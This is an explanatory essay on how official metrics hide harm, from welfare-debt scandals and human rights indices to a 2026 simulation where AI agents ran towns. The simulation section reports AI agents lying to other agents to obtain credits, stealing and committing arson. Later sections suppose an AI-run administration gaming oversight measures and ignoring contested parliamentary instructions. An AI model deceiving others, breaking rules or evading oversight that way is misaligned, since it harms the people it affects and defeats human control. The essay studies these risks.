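In all four cases, the success figure went up when the system harmed more people. The figure and the harm overlapped most in Xinjiang, where a completed case could simply be a detention, and only partly in Australia. When officials recalculated Robodebts properly, they found that some people owed at least as much as the department had collected. The total therefore mixed real overpayments with false ones, and nobody could tell from it how much was false.

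A figure like this also makes anyone who fixes the system look worse. Suppose an agency reports 10,000 fraud findings a year and 93 per cent are wrong. If it corrects the software, next year's total drops to 700. A minister who has promised to be tough on fraud will then have to explain a 93 per cent fall in fraud findings, although the agency is catching as many cheats as before.

### How much do appeal reversals reveal?

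Reversal rates are a promising warning sign because someone outside the agency has looked at the evidence. But the rate depends on whether it is a share of all decisions or only of those appealed. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 people accused of fraud appeal and 460 win. The agency can truthfully announce that fewer than 5 per cent of its decisions have been overturned, even though it lost 92 per cent of appeals.

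Neither figure gives the overall error rate, which could be anywhere from 4.6 per cent, if every unchallenged accusation was correct, to 99.6 per cent, if they were all wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate too high an estimate, but frightened or badly informed people may not appeal however strong their case is.

An agency can estimate the error rate among cases that nobody appealed by checking a random sample of them. If reviewers drew 100 and found 90 wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points. Michigan's reviews came far too late for most victims, but they suggest that the appeals had been a good guide to the overall error rate. The review of automated findings, which didn't depend on anyone appealing, put the error rate at 93 per cent, compared with 92 per cent on appeal.

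Appeals were less informative elsewhere. Dutch courts upheld the rule that was ruining families, so a low reversal rate would have been falsely reassuring. People in Xinjiang's camps had no independent court to appeal to. In Australia, the tribunal repeatedly identified the central error, but each ruling applied to only one claimant, and the department did not act on the pattern.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman now recommends that agencies give their senior executives quarterly figures on how often the tribunal overturns decisions, including trends in settled cases. Tracking settlements would help because an agency can keep its formal reversal rate low by settling every case it expects to lose. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended publishing significant first-level welfare rulings, so that outsiders could see a pattern even if officials ignored it.

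An agency that knows about a ruling isn't obliged to follow it in every case. In October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced that it would review another group of welfare debts using its own interpretation of the law, although a tribunal decision that August had cast doubt on the department's method.

### More recent cases

In 2025 Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families after travel records suggested they had left the country for good. The records were missing many return journeys, and some parents had only been on holiday. As with Robodebt in Australia, officials used incomplete data and asked families to prove them wrong, and the government had announced the expected savings in advance, in this case £350 million over five years. Journalists exposed the errors within months, much faster than in Australia, and the authority apologised and changed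 its checks.

In another Australian case, the ombudsman found in 2025 that an automated system for enforcing jobseekers' obligations had led to the unlawful cancellation of 964 people's payments between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had changed the law to require officials to consider each person's circumstances, but the system carried on as before.

### Would more capable AI make the same mistakes?

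These systems were simple. Robodebt's central operation was a division anyone could do on a calculator, and people had chosen the policies that all four systems served. A capable AI system would know that students often work for only part of the year, and it could collect the missing payslips. The Australian department had stopped using its legal powers to get them from employers because it was cheaper to make claimants find them. If AI had made that work nearly free, most of the false debts might never have arisen. Replacing a crude system with a more capable one could do a lot of good.

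Australian officials persisted with income averaging although their own analysis had shown its faults in 2014. In 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, took her concerns directly to the head of the department, who failed to engage with them. Officials wanted the savings, and they knew ministers did too. A more capable system with the same target would have the same reason to carry on. Michigan collected penalties from people who never received proper notice, and a system that maximised collections could also learn to pursue the people least likely to appeal.

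The older systems were also easier to challenge because they were simple. Amato could see at once what had gone wrong with her debt, and the same rule had produced hundreds of thousands of others, so her case undermined them all. If an AI system weighed a thousand facts differently for each person, a successful appeal might establish only that it had been wrong about that person. Even the Xinjiang app, which followed fairly simple rules, took Human Rights Watch about a year to analyse.

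Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch repayment demands ended because people outside the agencies could publish their findings, sue or question ministers, and because governments eventually gave way. Xinjiang's official statistics contained some of the clearest warnings, but nobody there could use them to make the government stop.

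## What did the indicators say when AI agents ran simulated towns?

Human ministers and police chiefs chose what those four systems were for. The closest thing to a trial of government by AI itself is *Emergence World*, a 2026 simulation in which the New York company Emergence AI let AI agents run five virtual towns for 15 days. The company kept a scorecard for each town, and the software logged everything the agents did, so researchers could compare the scores with what had happened.

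### Ten agents and a scorecard

Each town started with the same ten characters, who had jobs such as conflict mediator or resource strategist. They could visit about 40 locations and choose from more than 120 actions, including hugging, blogging, voting and setting fire to buildings. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents constantly lost energy and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents could win by pitching their achievements to one another, ask for as gifts, or steal.

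Only the language model behind the agents varied. Four towns ran on one model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. The researchers scored 11 aspects of each town, and five of them matter most here:

- *Survival* is the number of agents alive at the end.
- *Crimes* are completed punches, thefts and arsons.
- *Approval* is the share of all votes that agents cast in favour of proposals.
- *Inequality* is the Gini coefficient of the agents' credits, which is 0 if they all hold the same amount and approaches 1 if one agent in a large group holds everything.
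- *Soft violations* are acts such as lying or buying votes, which agents commit through ordinary speech. The table shows only confirmed deceptions.

| Town | Alive at end | Crimes | Approval | Confirmed deceptions | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 98% | 18 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% | 5 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 55–85% | 12 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 55–85% | 4 | none |
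| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | no votes | 0 | none |

The crime figures come from the company's post, which gives one for every town. The post counts 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the researchers also published a breakdown by agent that adds up to 237, so there is no single agreed number even with a complete log. The counts may define crime differently, since Emergence AI's project page includes intimidation and the researchers' later definition does not. Definitions may not explain the whole gap, because the breakdown lists 28 arsons by an agent called Flora, while the researchers' account of Flora's arson campaign puts the total at 56.

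### Low crime in a dying town

The GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes, but all its agents died within a week because they didn't keep their energy from running out. The crime count omitted these deaths because running out of energy isn't a crime. El Salvador's homicide count similarly omits alleged gang members killed in confrontations with the security forces.

High crime didn't predict deaths either. The Grok town (183 crimes in about four days) and the Gemini town (683 in 15 days) both had roughly 46 crimes a day, but everyone in the Grok town died and everyone in the Gemini town survived.

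In the mixed town, crimes rose steeply for about 11 days and then levelled off. According to the company's post, this happened when seven of the ten agents died. The simplest explanation is that few agents were left to commit crimes or suffer them, though the researchers suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. On a chart, the levelling off looks like a town calming down.

A high survival rate can hide a high crime rate. *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, credits both Claude and Gemini with having "maintained order". The OECD doesn't endorse these entries as its own view. All ten Gemini agents survived, but their town had the most crimes of any.

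### What 98 per cent approval means

A proposal passed once seven of the ten agents supported it, including the proposer. Agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, only about seven of them against. On the researchers' scale, 55 to 85 per cent approval is healthy and anything higher is rubber-stamping, although they add that so much voting suggests real engagement. The agents had instructions to weigh the pros and cons and not to vote for everything.

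Part of the 98 per cent may come from the voting rule. A proposal passed automatically once it had six votes in favour, and the Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so most proposals seem to have passed before the other three agents voted. A proposal with six supporters and three opponents could therefore score 100 per cent if the supporters voted first.

Approval of 98 per cent could mean that a town passed only sensible laws or that nobody read them. Ten copies of one model may also think alike, though ten copies of Gemini disagreed much more often. On the first day, the Claude town passed a tax that took credits from inactive agents, who needed credits to stay alive. The town went on to add 32 articles to its constitution, the most of any town. The number of articles doesn't show whether agents obeyed them, as the researchers point out, or whether the articles were fair.

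### Inequality among the survivors

The researchers calculated the Gini coefficient only for agents who were still alive, and left out the two extinct towns. They acknowledge both limits, but the effect can be large. If seven of ten agents run out of credits and die, leaving three with five credits each, the Gini coefficient is 0 for the survivors but 0.7 when the dead are included.

The mixed town's score of 0.59 has another problem. With only three agents, the standard formula can't give a result above

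$$\frac{3-1}{3} \approx 0.67,$$

whereas with ten agents it can reach 0.9. To get 0.59 from three agents, one of them must hold about nine-tenths of all the credits. The researchers' scale starts to report "substantial concentration" at 0.60, so this town escaped the warning by 0.01.

The mixed town also looked best on economic activity. Its agents transferred an average of 4.44 credits each per day, above the 1.0 that the researchers associate with a well-functioning economy, while the Claude town averaged 0.81. The mixed town also produced the most public writing and was the only one where at least three agents had visited every building. Ranking the towns by activity would therefore put the mixed town first, even though seven of its ten residents died.

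### How the researchers found the lies

Punches and thefts were easy to count because each had its own command in the software. Lies were just text, so the researchers had another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions, including private diary entries, and flag any that looked deceptive. They checked each flag against records the agents couldn't alter, mainly the ledger of credit transfers. Most of the lies they confirmed were about money. An agent would tell others it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when the ledger showed it still had some.

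The model flagged 29 actions in the Claude town, and the ledger showed that 18 were lies. The other 11 belonged to two experiments in which agents spread false claims on purpose to see how others would respond, and the researchers set these aside. In the mixed town, the model flagged 28 actions. The researchers confirmed 12, rejected seven and had no record for checking the other nine, so between seven and 16 of the flags were wrong.

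When an agent truthfully reported that another had stolen from it or burned down a building, the model sometimes flagged the report as fabricated. It also wrongly flagged open offers to buy votes as lies. A government that used this model to score its officials' honesty would have marked down officials who reported crimes. The model made no such mistakes in the Claude town, perhaps because there were no crimes there to report.

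The Claude town had the most confirmed deceptions, but this is weak evidence that its agents were the least honest. One lie sent to five agents counted as five, and the town's 29 flags came from only about six episodes. The town also lasted much longer than the Grok town, which had nearly the same daily rate, with four confirmed lies in about four days. A Gemini model judging Gemini agents may have been lenient, and it would have missed lies of omission. The safer conclusion is that agents who never broke a rule against violence or theft still cheated one another.

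The researchers argue that the first week was enough to tell how each town would turn out. That was true of crime, but the model flagged nothing in the Claude town until the tenth day, so an inspector who spent the first week there would have found no crime and no deception.

An official record could be wrong even when nobody was trying to deceive. Agents in the mixed town proposed adding a new resident called Lux, and the AI administrator that handled proposals marked the plan as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival anyway, and two of them published a letter of welcome.

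### Was the Claude town a stable democracy?

Angelo (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, called the Claude town a "largely stable democratic society with zero crime". The figures support "stable" and "zero crime", but "democratic" is harder to justify because the agents voted constantly and hardly ever voted no. In *Research simulation*, the German technology journalist Riethmüller wrote that such agreement could only mean Claude had created either a perfect world or "a kind of GDR" where nobody could deviate from the majority.

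The blogger Henle thinks commentators paid too much attention to the violent towns. A society that destroys itself is alarming, but the damage stops when it collapses. Henle worries more about a competent society with bad aims, because it can keep going for decades. It might not start out with bad aims. A productive society of AI agents attracts people who depend on it and want to influence it, and small distortions gradually become rules. Meanwhile, its services still work and its indicators still look good.

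Henle supports this with general references to human history and offers no new data. Nothing in the results suggests that the agents in the Claude town had bad aims, and lying to get a credit is petty. But the scorecard probably would not have revealed bad aims if the agents had them. If the same ten agents had governed a hundred human residents and voted almost unanimously to cut off food to five of them, every figure in the Claude row of the table could have stayed the same. The scorecard covers only the agents, and it counts acts such as punches, thefts and arsons, not lawful decisions to starve someone.

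### Does good behaviour carry over to a mixed town?

Claude agents committed no crimes in a town of their own, but one of the two in the mixed town did. The company concludes that safety depends on the whole population, so testing a model on its own isn't enough. The evidence about Claude is thin, because it consists of one threat and two thefts by a single agent, all against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down the Claude agent's home twice. The two Claude agents took more than 8,000 other actions without committing an offence.

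Grok's agents changed much more. Offences made up 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. The Grok town fell into cycles of retaliation on the first day, so calmer neighbours may explain why its agents behaved better in the mixed town. Either way, a government that tested its policing and welfare systems separately couldn't assume that the results would hold once the two interacted.

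### How much weight can the towns bear?

The company ran each configuration several times and published one representative run. It reports that the general outcomes were consistent across runs but the numbers varied, so small differences in the table mean little. The researchers chose cheap models because two weeks of simulation requires a huge number of model calls. Agents running on more capable models might have remembered to recharge, or lied more skilfully.

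The crimes are hard to interpret because the instructions partly encouraged them. Agents needed to maintain their "influence", and the instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do it, while warning that violence was criminal. The intelligence specialist's instructions were to take what it could, and the conflict mediator's were to use physical confrontations. Yetman (2026) argues in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* that models that break rules against violence may also ignore other restrictions. Some agents may instead have been playing their assigned characters.

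The researchers' labels for the towns are also rough. They called the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunctional", a category they define as having an intact population, although all ten agents had died.

In one respect, the simulation was an easier test of the indicators than an AI-run order would be. Nobody had told the agents to improve their town's crime count or Gini coefficient, so they had no reason to manipulate either. The scores were misleading because of what and whom the researchers chose to count. The agents also did not control the ledger that exposed their lies, whereas an AI administration might keep its own accounts.

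A second season began on 29 June 2026. It added models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, along with unexpected shocks that the company calls "black swan events", according to Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026). No results seem to have appeared by early December, and Yetman was still describing only the first season in late November. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

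## Can rights and human influence be measured directly?

The scorecard for the simulated towns did not cover whether the laws were fair or whether anyone could have overturned them. Political scientists have tried to score real countries on both. Their indices are closer to what matters in a quiet catastrophe than GDP or the crime rate, but they depend on human raters, and researchers disagree about whether those raters have been consistent over time.

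### How experts turn abuses into a score

The Political Terror Scale rates how widely a state uses violence against the people under its control. Coders read the annual country reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department and score each report from 1 to 5, without counting incidents. A 1 means political violence is absent or very rare, and a 5 means terror extends to the whole population.

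A rival index, CIRI, scores political imprisonment, torture, political killings and disappearances separately. A country gets 2 points for each kind of abuse that did not occur, 1 if there were fewer than 50 cases and 0 if there were 50 or more, so 50 disappearances and 5,000 get the same score. The reports often give no numbers, so coders judge from phrases that suggest isolated incidents or a pattern. Both indices would probably register the mass detentions in the imagined country, but neither covers wrongly cancelled benefits.

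Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, has about 4,200 experts rate countries on narrow questions, such as how violent an election was. Five to ten experts usually answer each question, and a statistical model combines their ratings. If one expert habitually rates the same events a point lower than colleagues do, the model treats that expert's 2 much like a colleague's 3. It gives less weight to experts who tend to rate in the opposite direction from everyone else, and reports wider uncertainty when experts disagree.

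V-Dem then builds its electoral democracy index from five components: the right to vote, whether officials are elected, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. It averages two results, one from adding the components and one from multiplying them. Suppose four components score 1 and freedom of expression scores 0.2. With equal weights, adding gives 0.84, multiplying gives 0.2, and the index is 0.52. A simple average would be 0.84, so the multiplication makes censorship harder to miss in a country with good elections.

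### When better monitoring makes a country look worse

Brazil was a military dictatorship until 1985. Its average score on the Political Terror Scale was 3 in the 1970s and 1980s, then worsened to 4 in the 1990s, under democracy. Clark and Sikkink (2010), in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, doubt that Brazilians were really worse off. Amnesty's 1976 report described 800 political prisoners, 23 disappearances and systematic torture, and coders gave Brazil a 3. By 1987 Amnesty could send investigators into the country and had begun reporting on police brutality against criminal suspects and the state's failure to prosecute hired gunmen. The police may have been just as violent in the 1970s, when hardly anyone was documenting it.

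Clark and Sikkink call this the human rights information paradox: as monitors find out more, a country can appear to get worse. They tested for it by comparing scores with the length of the reports. After allowing for the previous year's score and the score based on the other organisation's report, an Amnesty entry 700 words longer than another, a typical difference, went with a score about a fifth of a point worse on the five-point scale. The length of State Department reports had a much smaller effect. The political scientist David Richards called these information effects a myth, and Clark and Sikkink replied in *Response to David L. Richards* (2016), defending their use of word counts.

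The sources can also be too lenient. In 1982, when Guatemala's army was massacring Mayan villagers, the State Department reported that the army's conduct had improved by the end of the year. The Reagan administration wanted better relations with the Guatemalan government. A secret CIA cable from the period described the army's orders to destroy every town that cooperated with the guerrillas. Coders score what the published report contains, so the indices reproduced its distortion.

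An AI-run order could improve its score by expelling investigators, since they can report more when a country lets them in. A very closed country can still get a terrible score if refugees describe what happened there, but quieter abuses would be easy to miss.

Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, tried to correct for the paradox. Average scores had been roughly flat for 35 years, but he argued that monitors had become stricter over that time. They looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse. In 1999, for example, the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once classed as inhuman treatment might in future count as torture.

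His model treats a country's respect for rights, $\theta$, as something nobody observes directly. In simplified form, the chance that a report leads coders to record frequent torture in year $t$ is

$$P = F(\alpha_t - \beta\theta), \qquad F(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the strictness of the monitors and $\beta$ is how closely the torture score follows respect for rights. Suppose that $\alpha_t$ and $\beta\theta$ are both 0 in 1980, and both 1 in 2010. The chance is 50 per cent in both years, although respect has improved. Under the 1980 standard it would have fallen to 27 per cent.

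A flat score could equally mean that neither respect nor strictness had changed. To distinguish the two explanations, Fariss uses records of genocides and other mass killings, which researchers update as new evidence appears. He assumes that the standard for recording these killings has stayed constant. If they become rarer while torture scores stay flat, the model estimates that respect has improved and monitors have become stricter. By this estimate, human rights have improved since the 1970s.

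Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replaced all the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers. Fariss's model still produced an identical improving trend, so the trend came from the data on mass killings. When they gave every kind of abuse a similar influence, the improvement disappeared. Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replied that Cingranelli and Filippov had misunderstood the standard, which concerns how monitors write their reports, not how academics code them. He also reported simulations that supported his conclusion.

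Fariss is probably right that monitors have become stricter, because the reports show the change. But his model corrects for this by using massacres as a fixed baseline, which would be risky in an AI-run order because a quiet catastrophe may involve no massacres. If a government stopped massacring its opponents and imprisoned far more of them instead, the model could attribute some of the extra reports of imprisonment to stricter monitoring.

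### Is democracy declining, or are experts gloomier?

The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and finds that democracy for the average person in the world is back to its 1978 level. In V-Dem's classification, the United States is no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026) reports that about 74 per cent of people live in autocracies and 7 per cent in liberal democracies, and that freedom of expression declined in 44 countries in 2025.

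V-Dem weights its figure for "the average person" by population, so the result can depend heavily on a few large countries. Suppose one of ten countries has 40 per cent of their combined population. If its score falls by 0.2 while the other nine each rise by 0.02, the weighted average drops by 0.068, but the simple average of countries drops by only 0.002. Weighting by population makes sense when the question is how many people have lost their rights.

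Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, questioned whether there had been a general decline in democracy. They used facts on which any informed person would agree instead of expert ratings. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares had, if anything, fallen. Leaders weren't evading term limits more often. More journalists were in jail than in the early 2000s, but fewer were being killed. Little and Meng argued that if would-be autocrats were rigging the media and the courts, they should be winning more elections. They suspected that years of news about democratic decline had made V-Dem's experts harsher, though they accepted that some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, had really become less democratic.

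Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who include several of V-Dem's leaders, concede in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the project's model probably could not adjust if all the experts on a country became stricter at once. They think this unlikely because experts answer specific questions about countries they know well. They also argue that election data can miss backsliding, because elected leaders now tend to weaken courts, the press and civil society gradually, without the ballot-stuffing that would show up in those data. "Objective" data also require judgement, for instance when a coder has to decide whether a new president belongs to the old ruling party.

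*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) offers some experimental evidence on whether pessimism about the world affects how experts rate their own country. It surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, of whom 88 per cent thought that democracy had declined worldwide. Half answered a question about the world before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial improvement), their average rating was 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The same question significantly lowered experts' average rating for the quality of local restaurants, from 0.71 to 0.63. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep global pessimism out of their judgements in their own subject.

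The result is weak evidence against Little and Meng. One survey question can't shift experts' judgments as much as a decade of headlines might, especially if the experts are already pessimistic, and only about a fifth of them took part. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) supports a middle position. It uses observable facts to predict the scores of three established indices, and finds that democracy has declined, but later and less than some of those indices suggest.

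Whoever is right about the last decade, election results would be a poor test of an AI-run order, because parties could keep losing office at the usual rate even if it made no difference who won. In the imagined country, parliament voted to restore benefit hearings and the software carried on as before, yet the turnover data would still look like a healthy democracy's. An expert who followed the welfare agency closely might notice the problem, but V-Dem would record it only if one of its questions covered it.

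### Estimating victims whom nobody listed

Mass killings often claim many more victims than any list records. Guatemala's truth commission documented nearly 30,000 killings and disappearances but estimated that as many as 200,000 people had died. Excess mortality can reveal unlisted deaths if the state records deaths honestly. If it doesn't, statisticians can estimate the toll by comparing lists of victims compiled by different organisations.

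Suppose a church has the names of 600 people killed by the security forces and a legal aid group has 400, with 120 names on both lists. The church knew about 120 of the lawyers' 400 cases, or 30 per cent. If it also knew about 30 per cent of all the victims, its 600 names imply a total of

$$N = \frac{600 \times 400}{120} = 2{,}000.$$

Between them, the lists contain 600 + 400 − 120 = 880 different people, so 1,120 victims are on neither. The margin of error from chance alone is about 270 either way.

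The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a victim no more or less likely to be on the other. It also requires that both organisations count the same kind of death in the same place and period, and that someone can tell when two entries refer to the same person.

A state could break the independence assumption by making some victims unreachable. Imagine that half of the 2,000 victims came from villages where everyone is too frightened to talk to outsiders. The church and the lawyers still collect 600 and 400 names, but all from the other 1,000 victims. Each name is now twice as likely to turn up on the other list, so the expected overlap is 240 and the formula gives

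$$\frac{600 \times 400}{240} = 1{,}000.$$

The frightened villages are now missing from the estimate. Any family that was killed entirely would be missing too, because no one would be left to report the deaths.

A state could also inflate the estimate to discredit it. If agents gave the church 400 invented names, its list would grow to 1,000 and the estimate would rise to 3,333. The state could also alter identity records so that the same person appears under different names, which would reduce the overlap between lists and raise the estimate. With three or more lists, statisticians can check whether some overlap more than they should and adjust for it, but no number of lists will account for people who had no chance of appearing on any.

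Peru shows how much can depend on who compiled the lists of victims. Its Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated the war of 1980 to 2000 between the state and the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path. The commission had records of about 24,000 people killed or disappeared. In 2003 its statisticians estimated the true number at 69,280, give or take about 8,000, and attributed 46 per cent of the deaths to Shining Path and 30 per cent to the state.

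Human rights groups had mostly documented abuses by the state, so Shining Path's victims seldom appeared on more than one list. The statisticians therefore estimated the guerrillas' killings indirectly, by estimating a combined total and subtracting the killings by others. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendón estimated each side's killings directly and got about 48,000 deaths in all, with the state responsible for more than Shining Path. Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, who had worked on the original study, defended their method and replied that the data on Shining Path's victims were too sparse for Rendón's. Their new analysis with their colleague David Sulmont, using more data and newer techniques, gave about 58,000 deaths, but Rendón stood by his criticism.

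Even the lowest of these estimates is about twice the documented number, so comparing lists revealed many killings that counting names had missed. Comparing lists was much less reliable for determining who did the killing, because that depended on victims whom few organisations had recorded.

The method also works for other wrongs. An investigator could compare a legal aid group's list of people wrongly cut off from benefits with a food bank's. In El Salvador, Socorro Jurídico Humanitario and Cristosal have each counted deaths in custody, and matching the names on their lists could give a rough estimate of the deaths both missed. That estimate would probably be too low, since the two groups are likely to hear from the same families.

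### Measuring whether people still have influence

Overlapping lists cannot measure a loss of human influence, because it has no separate victims to name. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will stop serving people once people are no longer needed. They propose a research agenda for measuring human influence in the economy, culture and politics, but do not calculate any of the measures. The last column below is conjecture about how an administration or a company could improve each figure without giving people more influence.

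| Area | Proposed measure | Cheap way to improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Book AI output as ordinary software |
| Economy | Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Have a person sign each one |
| Economy | Spending by AI systems without supervision | Name a supervisor who never looks |
| Culture | Share of popular content made mainly by people | Put a human name on AI work |
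| Culture | How common and how deep relationships with AI are | Define "relationship" narrowly |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Pass short laws that leave the details to software |
| Politics | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Describe the system as advisory |
| Politics | Whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes | Obey only when little is at stake |

Most of these measures track AI's activity, which is not the same as people's loss of influence. A parliament might use AI to draft every bill but still argue over the drafts and throw out half of them, while a parliament that writes its own bills might find that no agency carries them out. Kulveit and colleagues say that distinguishing AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces them is an open problem. They also point out that, unlike a thermometer, which can be checked in boiling water, a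 measure of influence often has no outside reference point.

Another difficulty is that people's influence today doesn't show whether they can keep it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the two. $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$ is how much effective influence people have at time $t$, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the probability that people will avoid permanently losing influence, given that a specified hazardous process is under way, such as the gradual transfer of decisions to AI.

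A country under a human dictator could have a low $H$ and a fairly high $Q$, because dictators die and their officials can change sides. In a country that has handed its administration to AI, voters might still get what they ask for, which makes $H$ high. But $Q$ could be low if nobody remembers how to run the agencies and the software can't be replaced. In a survey on whether citizens think the government listens to them, the AI-run country would score higher than the dictatorship, even though it is in more danger.

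Sienicki and Sienicki say their scale for $H$ is uncalibrated, so a score of 0.6 has no agreed meaning yet. $Q$ is even harder to calibrate. A weather forecaster can check how often it rained on days with a 70 per cent forecast, but a permanent loss of influence could happen only once, and by then the estimate would be useless. Researchers can still measure things that $Q$ plausibly depends on, such as how many officials could process benefit claims without the software, or how long it would take to replace a supplier.

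A few studies bear on parts of this agenda, but none of them measures whether people can still change what a government does. The OECD's survey and the search for AI-assisted writing in official documents give some idea of how much governments use AI. In the 2026 study *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though more often in personal matters such as relationships. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. A company that judged its AI by customer ratings could therefore weaken its customers' judgement while its ratings rose.

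### Which measures could become targets?

The share of decisions made mainly by AI would be among the easiest figures to game. If a law required a human to approve every benefit decision, an agency with 10,000 decisions a day could give the job to ten officials. Each would have less than half a minute per case, even working eight hours without a break. The agency could then report that people make all its decisions. Measures of human-made content and unsupervised spending have the same weakness, because they depend on labels that are easy to change.

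Expert ratings are harder to game directly, since an administration would have to persuade or frighten many people who know the country well. But experts get much of their information from the press, official documents and other researchers. If AI systems produced most of that material, the same bias could reach every expert, and V-Dem's model probably could not correct for it. Lists of victims also depend on people being willing to talk.

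The most useful entry in the table is whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes, because it concerns human influence itself. An investigator could check whether agencies complied with each parliamentary vote and court ruling in a year. But counting compliance alone would be misleading, because the count would include instructions to do what the system was going to do anyway.

Suppose parliament gives the agencies 100 instructions in a year. Ninety adopt the AI systems' own recommendations and ten go against them. If the agencies carry out 95, the compliance rate is 95 per cent. But if all five failures were among the ten contested instructions, the agencies followed parliament in only half of the cases where it disagreed with the AI systems. The lower figure is a better measure of parliament's influence, but even that would be too high if the administration had persuaded parliament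 not to ask for anything the administration opposed.

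## How could measurement be kept out of the reach of the system it judges?

An investigator checking whether agencies obey parliament will learn little if the agencies can choose who investigates, clean up before the visit, or write the files the investigator reads. Three rules make such manipulation harder: the judged party should neither pick nor pay the measurer, checks should come at random, and the judged party should not know exactly what the measurer will look at. Field experiments support independent auditors and random checks fairly well, but the case for secrecy rests mostly on theory.

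### Who hires the auditor?

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by a firm they choose and pay. Regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of 24,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

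Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement together with the state regulator. They studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half carried on as before. For the rest, four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
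3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants that still hired their own auditors. The approximate shares of readings within the legal limit were:

| Who chose and paid the auditor | According to the auditor | According to the engineers |
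|---|---|---|
| The plant | 85% | 56% |
| The researchers | 67% | 62% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and gave their own clients more favourable reports than they gave the plants assigned to them, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors six months after the last audits, though the difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear an accurate report, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator usually threatened to close a plant when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but seldom did so when a plant was slightly over.

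The four changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus mattered. A flat fee alone would probably have done little, since a plant could still have paid the auditor on the side. About 30 per cent of plants in both groups submitted no audit. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade after two years if the engineers started colluding with the auditors.

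### Statisticians on the government's payroll

In Gujarat, a regulator had authority over the factories and could change the rules. A national statistical office has a harder problem, because the government whose record it measures pays its staff and usually appoints its head.

On 1 August 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, partway through a four-year term. That morning the bureau had reported weak job growth and cut its estimates for the previous two months. Trump called the numbers "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, but offered no evidence.

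Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that no evidence of manipulation has emerged since then either. The bureau kept publishing unwelcome figures, including job losses and a jump in inflation. On 7 August 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the bureau, as its new head, a few hours after the bureau published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal.

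A new head of the bureau would find it hard to falsify the figures without help. Matsumoto told senators that he would be the bureau's only political appointee, and that career staff would approve any change of method and announce it in advance. That safeguard may weaken, because the Trump administration plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees, and Erica Groshen, a former head of the bureau, fears that statisticians will be among them.

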